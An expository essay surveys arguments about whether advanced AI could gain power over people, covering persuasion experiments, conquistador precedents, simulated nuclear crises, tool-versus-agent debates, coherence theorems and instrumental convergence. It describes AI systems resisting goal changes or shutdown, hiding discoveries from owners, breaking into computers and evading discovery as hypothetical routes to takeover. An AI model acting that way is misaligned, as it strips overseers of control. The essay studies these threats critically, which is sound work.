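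There is little sign of an explosion so far. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. That could mean that AI does less than half of the company's research work, which would keep the total speed-up below 2 however fast AI became at its share. But AI might also do 90 percent of the work only twice as fast as people, for a total speed-up of 1.8. In that case, making AI ten times as fast as people would raise the total speed-up to 5.3.

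## From ability to power over people

Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine, which helped Britain build a global empire, but he died in poverty. A discovery can make a country more powerful and do little for the discoverer, so a machine that made great discoveries wouldn't automatically gain power over people. It would have to get people to do things for it, or find a way to manage without them.

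### Patel's argument about authority

Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that make many people cooperate. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about this because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He gives the example of an American president, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because he can out-think them all.

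Patel accepts that a machine could have a politician's skills and drives. But companies currently train AI systems to be very good at particular valuable tasks, such as coding, and he sees only a weak connection between that kind of skill and power. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than a single machine to outwit everyone.

Game theory helps explain why it is hard to win authority by cleverness. Imagine 100 army officers, each of whom finds it safest to do whatever most of the others do. They will all obey the president if they expect each other to, and they will all mutiny if they expect a mutiny. A plotter who privately convinces ten officers that the president is a fool has achieved nothing yet, because those ten still expect the other 90 to obey. The political scientist Naunihal Singh analyses military coups this way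 in *Seizing Power*, which explains why plotters so often head for the radio station. However many officers they persuade in private, they need a broadcast to make each officer believe that the others have already changed sides.

### Social skill and copies

One reply to Patel is that social skill is also a product of the brain, as Yudkowsky and Soares say about charisma. A machine that can learn to code may also learn to flatter, bargain and judge whom to trust. Readers of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Some intelligence can be necessary for power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Swedish politicians, for example, score above average on intelligence tests. Leaders can also hire people with expertise they lack, such as physicists.

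In another reply, a reader of Patel's essay imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable AI system, all pursuing the same goals. A human leader needs authority because followers have their own interests and have to be paid, inspired or frightened into working together. Copies that shared a goal could work together without any of this, so they wouldn't need human trust to become a large, coordinated group.

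Even a coordinated group of AI copies still needs things that people control, such as electricity, chips and land. Copies also don't necessarily share a goal, since two copies of the same model may work for rival companies and follow opposite instructions.

Patel's alternative isn't especially reassuring. Suppose automated firms produce 0.1 percent of the world's output and grow by 30 percent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent. After about 30 years, they would produce as much as everyone else combined. Much would then depend on who controlled those firms, even if no machine had outwitted anybody.

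### What digital minds add

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. AI systems can take in and produce information very quickly, and today's language models can already read several books in seconds. More computing power can speed up their thinking or let them pursue more lines of thought at once. They can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet. They can move from one computer to another. People can copy them exactly, including their memories, and can pause, restore or restart them. AI systems can also share what they learn directly, while people have to compress it into words.

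The last two advantages matter most for organisations. When a company hires 1,000 people, it has to train each of them, and it loses much of what they learn when they leave. A thousand copies of a trained system would start with the same skills. If they pooled their lessons perfectly, each would gain 1,000 days of experience every day. Copies can also work round the clock, or 168 hours a week, compared with a typical employee's 40.

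But copies need chips, which cost money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. The decline would help both people who use AI and any AI system that opposed them.

Identical copies also have identical weaknesses. A thousand copies of KataGo would all lose to the same trick with a ring of stones, whereas at least one of a thousand human players would probably notice the danger. If copies share what they learn, a mistaken lesson can spread to all of them.

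### What a society gives its members

Grace argues that a person's intelligence explains little of what they can do. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Besides inherited knowledge, Bob has banks, instant communication and his rights as a citizen. An AI system could learn much of what people have written down, and Grace guesses it would do this better than people. But people would decide whether it could own property, sign contracts or hold office.

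She also thinks people confuse what one mind can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century. A machine somewhat more intelligent than von Neumann might speed up such a project, but we shouldn't expect it to replace the other 100,000 people. The amount of machine thinking therefore matters as well as its quality. The share that serves the machines' own goals matters too, since most of it might go into work that people assigned.

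If AI systems sell their work, their owners receive the money. Grace expects this to slow any growth in the systems' own power. Employers may also prefer people or simpler tools for sensitive jobs, because they can't tell what a machine's values are.

She tests the general argument for AI risk by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power, and can do far more than any individual. Yet most people consider them a manageable problem. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to say why. Plausible answers are that AI can be copied, works faster, and doesn't depend on human staff, whereas a corporation can't do something monstrous unless its employees go along with it.

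Most of these objections are about systems moderately better than people. Grace doesn't claim that they would hold for a machine as far ahead of people as the superintelligence Genewein and colleagues describe. She still considers the risk a reasonable concern.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Instead of intelligence, they prefer to speak of *capability*, meaning what a system can do, and *power*, meaning the ability to change its surroundings. Since humans gained most of their power from better knowledge and tools rather than larger brains, they regard AI as another tool that increases human power.

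Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, a catastrophe also requires capable systems to gain power and then use it against us. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that nobody can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give machines the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather deny systems that power by limiting what they can access, monitoring them and keeping people in charge of important decisions.

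Critics object that the essay treats people and their AI tools as a single unit, so that every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. This obscures how much the person contributes. For some years, a human working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but the human no longer adds anything useful. Critics also point out that companies already give AI systems access to email, code and customer data despite known flaws, because their competitors do the same.

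The distinction between ability and power seems sound, and it doesn't depend on the claim that people will always be useful partners. A system that designs excellent bridges has no power over traffic until somebody builds the bridges. But we can't infer from the distinction whether companies and governments will withhold power from capable systems, particularly if they make money by granting it.

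Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

### Persuasion against experts

The best evidence on persuasion comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something neutral.

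The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, and the best performer among them won £1,000. Some returned later for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

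| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research and 7 of practice | 9.7 |
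| AI models | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the highest estimate was about 4 points below the AI's. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

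The AI models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the groups, those who made more claims persuaded people more.

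The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying information quickly rather than from deeper insight into people. It might be smaller in spoken conversation, since reading out 294 words takes about two minutes. The claims also didn't have to be true, and participants who heard more false ones were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

### Larger models and better training

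If persuasion depended mainly on intelligence, much more capable models should be much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Across the models, each tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion. At that rate, a gain of 5 points would take about 1,400 times as much computing power (10^(5/1.59)).

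Training methods made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a program that predicted which of several replies would change a person's mind most. A small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when it used this program to choose its replies, which made it at least as persuasive as one of those GPT-4o versions. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

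These results suggest that training a model with more computing power makes it modestly more persuasive, but computing power is only a rough measure of intelligence. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, size wasn't reliably related to persuasiveness, so the effect of scale could be different for future systems. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and a company or government doesn't need the largest model to use these methods.

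### An opinion, a donation and obedience

Persuasion can also lead people to act. In the final experiment of the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, people who talked to these fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

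In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first one.

Small lasting effects could matter in a close election, especially if people talked to the AI more than once. In the 2025 study, roughly 40 percent of the shift remained after a month. If every monthly conversation added 13 points and 40 percent of the total remained by the next one, a person's shift would settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 just before it. This is only an illustration, because people may tire of the subject or hear the other side. A rival campaign could also use AI. If both campaigns depended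 on the same AI company, that company might have more influence than either campaign.

None of this amounts to obedience. Giving away part of an unexpected pound costs very little, and many people like to give to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised earlier persuasion tests for this reason, and the new results don't refute their prediction about self-interest. A ruler needs soldiers and tax collectors who follow orders every day, often against their own interests, while friends and rivals urge them not to.

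But someone who seeks power may need only a few helpers. In 2021 a young man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot that had encouraged him. He was mentally ill, and the chatbot may not have been the main cause. Still, we can't learn how often such encouragement works from an average over thousands of survey participants. If one person in 100,000 would do something dangerous for a chatbot, a system that talked to ten million people could find about 100 of them.

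### The conquistadors

Small groups have sometimes gained power over millions of people. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) discusses three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years.

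Kokotajlo argues that these men had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but that neither advantage was overwhelming. They began with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked and often quarrelled among themselves. He infers that an AI system might take over from a small start without being vastly superior to its opponents.

Historians give more of the credit to local people. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall stresses how much the Spaniards depended on indigenous allies. The Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs supplied tens of thousands of warriors for the final siege, in which fewer than 1,000 Spaniards took part. These allies had their own reasons to fight and didn't expect Spain to rule them afterwards.

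Disease also killed a large part of the population. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor who had taken power during the uprising that drove Cortés out. An epidemic may also have killed the Inca emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war that had just ended when Pizarro arrived. After readers objected that he had underrated disease, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might require times of chaos and disruption.

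Disease can't explain Afonso's success, since it gave Europeans no such advantage around the Indian Ocean. But he took ports that his ships could attack and supply, not the large states behind them, and he too had local help. His attack on Aden failed. Other expeditions did much worse. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them are known to have survived. Anyone who looks only at Cortés and Pizarro will overestimate how often a few hundred men could conquer an empire.

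The conquests are therefore weak evidence about intelligence. Nobody has shown that the Spaniards were cleverer than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses, ships and experience from earlier conquests in the Caribbean, and more men kept arriving from Spanish settlements. Their reliance on local allies suggests that they couldn't have won alone, which makes the precedent less worrying. But it also suggests that an outsider can gain control of a divided society without winning the trust of most of its members. An AI system might likewise need only one faction that hoped to use it against the others.

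### Simulated nuclear crises

Strength doesn't guarantee victory either. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

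GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, although it had the stronger nuclear forces, at 57 percent to 43. It usually announced restraint and then followed through, so its opponents learned that they could safely press forward. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

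Payne calls this the "superiority paradox". Weapons gave GPT-5.2 no advantage while its opponents believed it wouldn't use them. Its reasoning ability didn't decide the outcome either, because the same model lost every game under one condition and won most under the other. Threats weren't a reliable source of power. Opponents backed down only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear threat or attack.

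GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models, but the pattern is unlikely to be pure luck. If its six wins had been spread at random among those games, all six would have come in games with deadlines only about 3 percent of the time. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause. In two games, an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war. No model ever made a concession, even when losing, whereas human leaders sometimes do.

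The models also began each game as heads of state, with armies that obeyed every order. The simulation can therefore show how a leader might use power, but not how an AI system would obtain it.

### Ways for a machine to gain power

A machine that relies on persuasion needs an audience and a channel that people trust, and it may need to keep talking to that audience. A machine with money needs less trust, because people will work for a company whose owners they have never met as long as it pays them. A machine that traded well could buy computing power, hire lawyers and pay people to do physical work. But it would need an account and, under present laws, a person or company to own the money. A court could freeze the account, and the owner could keep the profits.

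A useful invention can bring money or military strength, but somebody has to test and build it. A new weapon needs materials, factories and people willing to operate it. Software needs much less, so an AI could gain influence more quickly from a discovery about computer security than from one about engines. The AI would also have to keep the discovery from its owners and competitors, or they would benefit too.

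People may also give a machine authority that it never tried to gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gradual process in which people delegate important decisions, lose influence over them and finally lose any realistic way to take them back. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide on loans and asks an employee to check 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day. She has about 29 seconds for each, so she will probably approve nearly all of them. After a few years, nobody at the bank may remember how to decide on loans without the system.

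This route requires less intelligence than the others. The machine only has to be cheaper or more convenient than the people it replaces, and it need not seek power. But delegation isn't necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to overrule a system and the means to replace it. A bank could keep trained loan officers, for example, but it would have to pay them while its competitors saved that money.

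Finally, a machine could take access that nobody gave it, as some AI agents did when they broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. It would need a security weakness and enough time before anyone noticed. To survive discovery, it would also need chips elsewhere to run on. Even then, it would depend on the people who supply electricity and replace broken parts, unless it could pay them, deceive them or build machines to do their work.

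## Whether high intelligence requires pursuing goals

A machine that recruits helpers, earns money or hides on someone else's computers does so to achieve a goal. If a machine could be highly intelligent without pursuing goals, people could use its answers with much less fear of losing control of it.

### Degrees of agency

A system has more agency if it has goals that stay the same across situations, plans over long periods, acts without being asked, and persists when something blocks it. These features don't always occur together. A thermostat acts without being asked and keeps heating if someone opens a window, but it plans nothing. The chess program Stockfish plans many moves ahead, but only after someone starts a game, and it does nothing to get more games. An athlete who trains for the Olympics for eight years, through injuries and without being told to, shows all four features to a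 high degree.

### Prediction without action

The weather program GraphCast takes in the state of the atmosphere and calculates a later one. It never compares possible actions, so even perfect forecasts wouldn't make it close a window before the rain. A navigation program comes closer to agency because it does compare actions. It scores many routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. The same search could also steer a self-driving car, so adding one step would turn the program into an agent. (AIXI combines prediction and choice in a similar way, and would be a pure predictor without the second part.)

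Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this distinction in a 2012 critique of MIRI. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, under which both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then explains the result to its user, while the agent carries out the action. If someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, the system might find two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool's user could read both plans and reject the first, but an agent might start carrying out the first plan before anyone could reject it.

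Karnofsky argued that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Yudkowsky replied that such a tool would be far from trivial to build, and that developers wouldn't obviously choose this design for AGI. The safety of tool AI also depends on the user, who may not notice a harmful side effect that the tool's summary leaves out.

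In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that very capable AI could consist of many services, each doing a limited job and then stopping. To build a bridge, an engineer might use one service to draft designs, another to test them for wind and a third to estimate the cost. Together the services could outperform any human firm, and some could even develop new services, without any of them having a long-term goal. Drexler doesn't dismiss the danger from agents, and describes the importance of such concerns as "assumed, not debated" in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

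In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. It would form theories that explain the data and answer questions with probabilities, without trying to bring about any outcome. People could use it for research or to supervise agents. For example, if an agent proposed to delete some files, Scientist AI might estimate a 3 percent chance of serious harm, and software set to block any action above 1 percent would stop the deletion. Such a guardrail would only be as reliable as its estimates, and the agent it supervised would still have goals.

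### Why people may build agents anyway

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose to agent AIs commercially. If a trading program needs a person to approve every trade, that person slows it down, so the firm has a reason to remove them. Customers also tend to want results rather than advice.

Carlsmith gives similar reasons to expect developers to build systems that plan. Such systems are useful, the most efficient ways to build capable AI may involve planning, and planning could emerge as a by-product of training on difficult tasks.

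Gwern also thinks agents will be better at learning. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a glue fails. Records of ten tests at random temperatures would narrow the range to about 170 degrees on average. If she instead chooses each temperature to halve the remaining range, as in the search for the infected blood sample, ten tests narrow it to about one degree. Hard questions require many such choices, including what to read, which calculation to try and when to abandon an approach. A system that makes these choices well is already choosing actions for their effect on a goal.

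But this goal can be very limited. A system that chooses temperatures for testing glue doesn't need a goal about the world in ten years, and a person can still run the tests. Gwern argues that an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has learned when acting doesn't help. This doesn't show that a tool can't be highly intelligent, though. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text they didn't choose.

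It may still be hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. Gwern notes that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents just by predicting text, much of which people wrote in pursuit of goals. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan a tool can find may involve using the tool itself. For example, if someone asks a tool how to run a delivery company more cheaply, it may answer that the tool should run the company.

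### The coherence argument

Another argument is that any sufficiently competent agent will act as if it were maximising something. Suppose an agent prefers a pear to an apple, a plum to a pear, and an apple to a plum. It starts with an apple and $10, and will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and $1 | Pear | $9 |
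| 2 | Pear and $1 | Plum | $8 |
| 3 | Plum and $1 | Apple | $7 |

After three trades, the agent has its apple back but is $3 poorer. After six more, it has an apple and $1. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

A *utility function* gives better outcomes higher numbers, and none can describe these preferences. The pear would need a higher number than the apple, the plum a higher number than the pear, and the apple a higher number than the plum. The apple's number would then have to be higher than itself, which is impossible.

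In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function. One condition, transitivity, rules out cycles like the one with the fruit. Another, completeness, requires that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Yudkowsky and others infer that competent agents will look like utility maximisers, since agents that don't will keep wasting resources.

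### Objections to the argument

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that a utility function can describe any behaviour. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. Karnofsky had likewise noted, in a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps. The argument rules out some behaviour only if we assume that the system cares about outcomes such as fruit and money. A system that cares about outcomes already has goals, so the argument can't show that it must have them.

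The philosopher Elliott Thornley criticized the completeness condition in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a boat. It would prefer the violin plus $50 to the violin alone, but not to the boat. If it valued the violin and the boat equally, the extra $50 would make it prefer the violin. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, since it neither prefers one to the other nor values them equally.

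Such an agent might trade the violin and $50 for the boat, and later trade the boat for the violin alone, which would leave it $50 poorer. But it can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up the violin and $50, so it refuses the violin alone and keeps the boat. This requires remembering its past options but not completing its preferences.

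The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), that the argument fails as it stands, though he thinks its failure can teach us something about how to model advanced AI. Money pumps also pose little risk to an agent that will never be offered one. Most people probably have some inconsistent preferences, yet few lose all their money to someone who exploits them.

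The coherence argument still gives an agent with goals a reason to remove inconsistencies that seriously interfere with those goals. It doesn't show that every intelligent system has goals, so how existing systems behave is also relevant.

### Do models use all their ability?

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as

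(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. If a model could average 17 by using its abilities fully but averages 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

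The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but a typical measurement was off by about 10 percent. Averaging nine measurements would reduce the typical error to about 3 percent. The researchers first tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only task, then simulated how well it would build towers if it measured that accurately. Other tasks involved planning and building two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distractions.

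They tested eight models, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

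More able models weren't consistently more goal-directed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when that was its whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. But the models' ranking by goal-directedness was similar across tasks, which suggests that the test measured a real trait.

These results are limited evidence that ability and goal-directedness can differ. All the tasks involved blocks, the models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the results of their own actions. Developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly, which would make them less likely to repeat measurements.

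The test also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with other goals may appear helpful because helping serves those goals.

### Consistent and random errors

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the assumption that a superintelligent system would pursue one goal consistently. He observed that people are the most intelligent animals, but are often a "hot mess" of changing and self-defeating aims. He asked some people to rank 60 machines, organisms, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. The entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But only 15 people took part, and they may have been judging how complicated an entity's goals are rather than how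 well it pursues them.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on AI models. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a man weighs 70 kilograms. A scale that always reads 73 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A scale that reads 67 half the time and 73 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*, so the first scale scores 0 and the second scores 1.

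Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and a family of Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model took every test. The models usually attempted each item at least 30 times. Their errors were more random on questions that led to longer reasoning. Within a single question, errors were also more random in longer attempts than in shorter ones, although both were right about equally often.

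On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they were about as random or slightly more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (random error), so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

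Averaging several attempts makes errors less random. If bias and variance each contribute half of the error, averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to a quarter, so its share of the remaining error falls from 50 to 20 percent. But a system that acts in the world often can't undo a bad attempt. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

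### Criticisms of the "Hot Mess" study

In a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure describes only the mix of errors. A model that made one mistake in a million attempts would get the maximum score if its mistakes were purely random, yet it could be extremely good at pursuing a goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model with far more variance than bias would still put us in a much better position. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence.

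RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. A commenter on the post noted that varied behaviour can be the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock is consistent but easy to beat. One of the study's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

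The finding about longer reasoning may also have a less interesting cause. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one. The extra variation would then come from the questions rather than the models.

Another commenter defended the study's basic idea. A system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, like a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Random failures are therefore some evidence against such a goal. But a system that hid its goal during testing wouldn't produce these consistent failures.

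Most of the tasks also had clear right answers and gave the models little reason to pursue anything else. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a system towards a badly chosen goal, consistent errors could come to dominate as it becomes more capable. The study is best read as evidence that more reasoning doesn't automatically make a model's behaviour more consistent, but it is only weak evidence about the goals of future systems.

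### Agency by design

Whether or not intelligence requires agency, AI companies are trying to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this to customer demand for systems that can carry out tasks.

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks such systems can complete. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and found that it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These figures are rough. A correction in March 2026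 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Long tasks are difficult for a system that can't recover from mistakes. If a 12-hour task consists of 144 five-minute steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, the system has to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time to succeed half the time. It can be less reliable at each step if it notices mistakes and tries again. Developers who want models to complete longer tasks therefore have a reason to train them to plan and to persist when something blocks them.

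Longer time horizons are compatible with the "Hot Mess" results, because a model can complete more long tasks even if a larger share of its remaining failures is random. But time horizons measure only part of agency. METR chooses the tasks and tells the model what counts as success, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model would start a project unasked or that it has a lasting goal of its own.

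## Whether capable systems with goals seek power

If a company builds a highly capable system with a lasting goal, the danger to people depends on what the goal is and on whether power would help the system reach it. Most arguments that such systems would be dangerous rest on two theses about these questions.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligence's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argued that members of an intelligent social species may care about loyalty, free-riders and reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

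The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Similarly, dogs can be gentle or vicious whatever their intelligence, but breeders who want gentle dogs usually get them.

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps the agent reach another goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that some instrumental goals serve most final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described several of these in 2008 as "basic AI drives", and Bostrom developed the idea. The usual list includes survival, resources, information, better thinking and keeping one's final goals unchanged. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer if someone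 changes that goal. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most items on the list are ways of gaining or keeping power.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one item on the list, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting any goal it has. This may be right about what counts as irrational. But if an AI with the goal of making paperclips foresees that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, that seems a good enough reason for it to resist the change.

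### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith combines these ideas into an argument about the years up to 2070. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
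2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will go so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power.
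6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives an estimate of the risk. Someone who thought each premise 60 percent likely, given the earlier ones, would get just under 5 percent. Carlsmith estimated each premise separately and also got about 5 percent in 2021, but by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Premise 5 depends on whether a bid for power would succeed. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that premises 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence. If power helps with nearly every goal, developers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power.

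### Does the argument use two notions of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise a shorter version of the argument. Its premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise requires *general intelligence*, which for them includes the ability to reconsider one's goals, while the second requires only *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. The argument is invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and Müller and Cannon argue that at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

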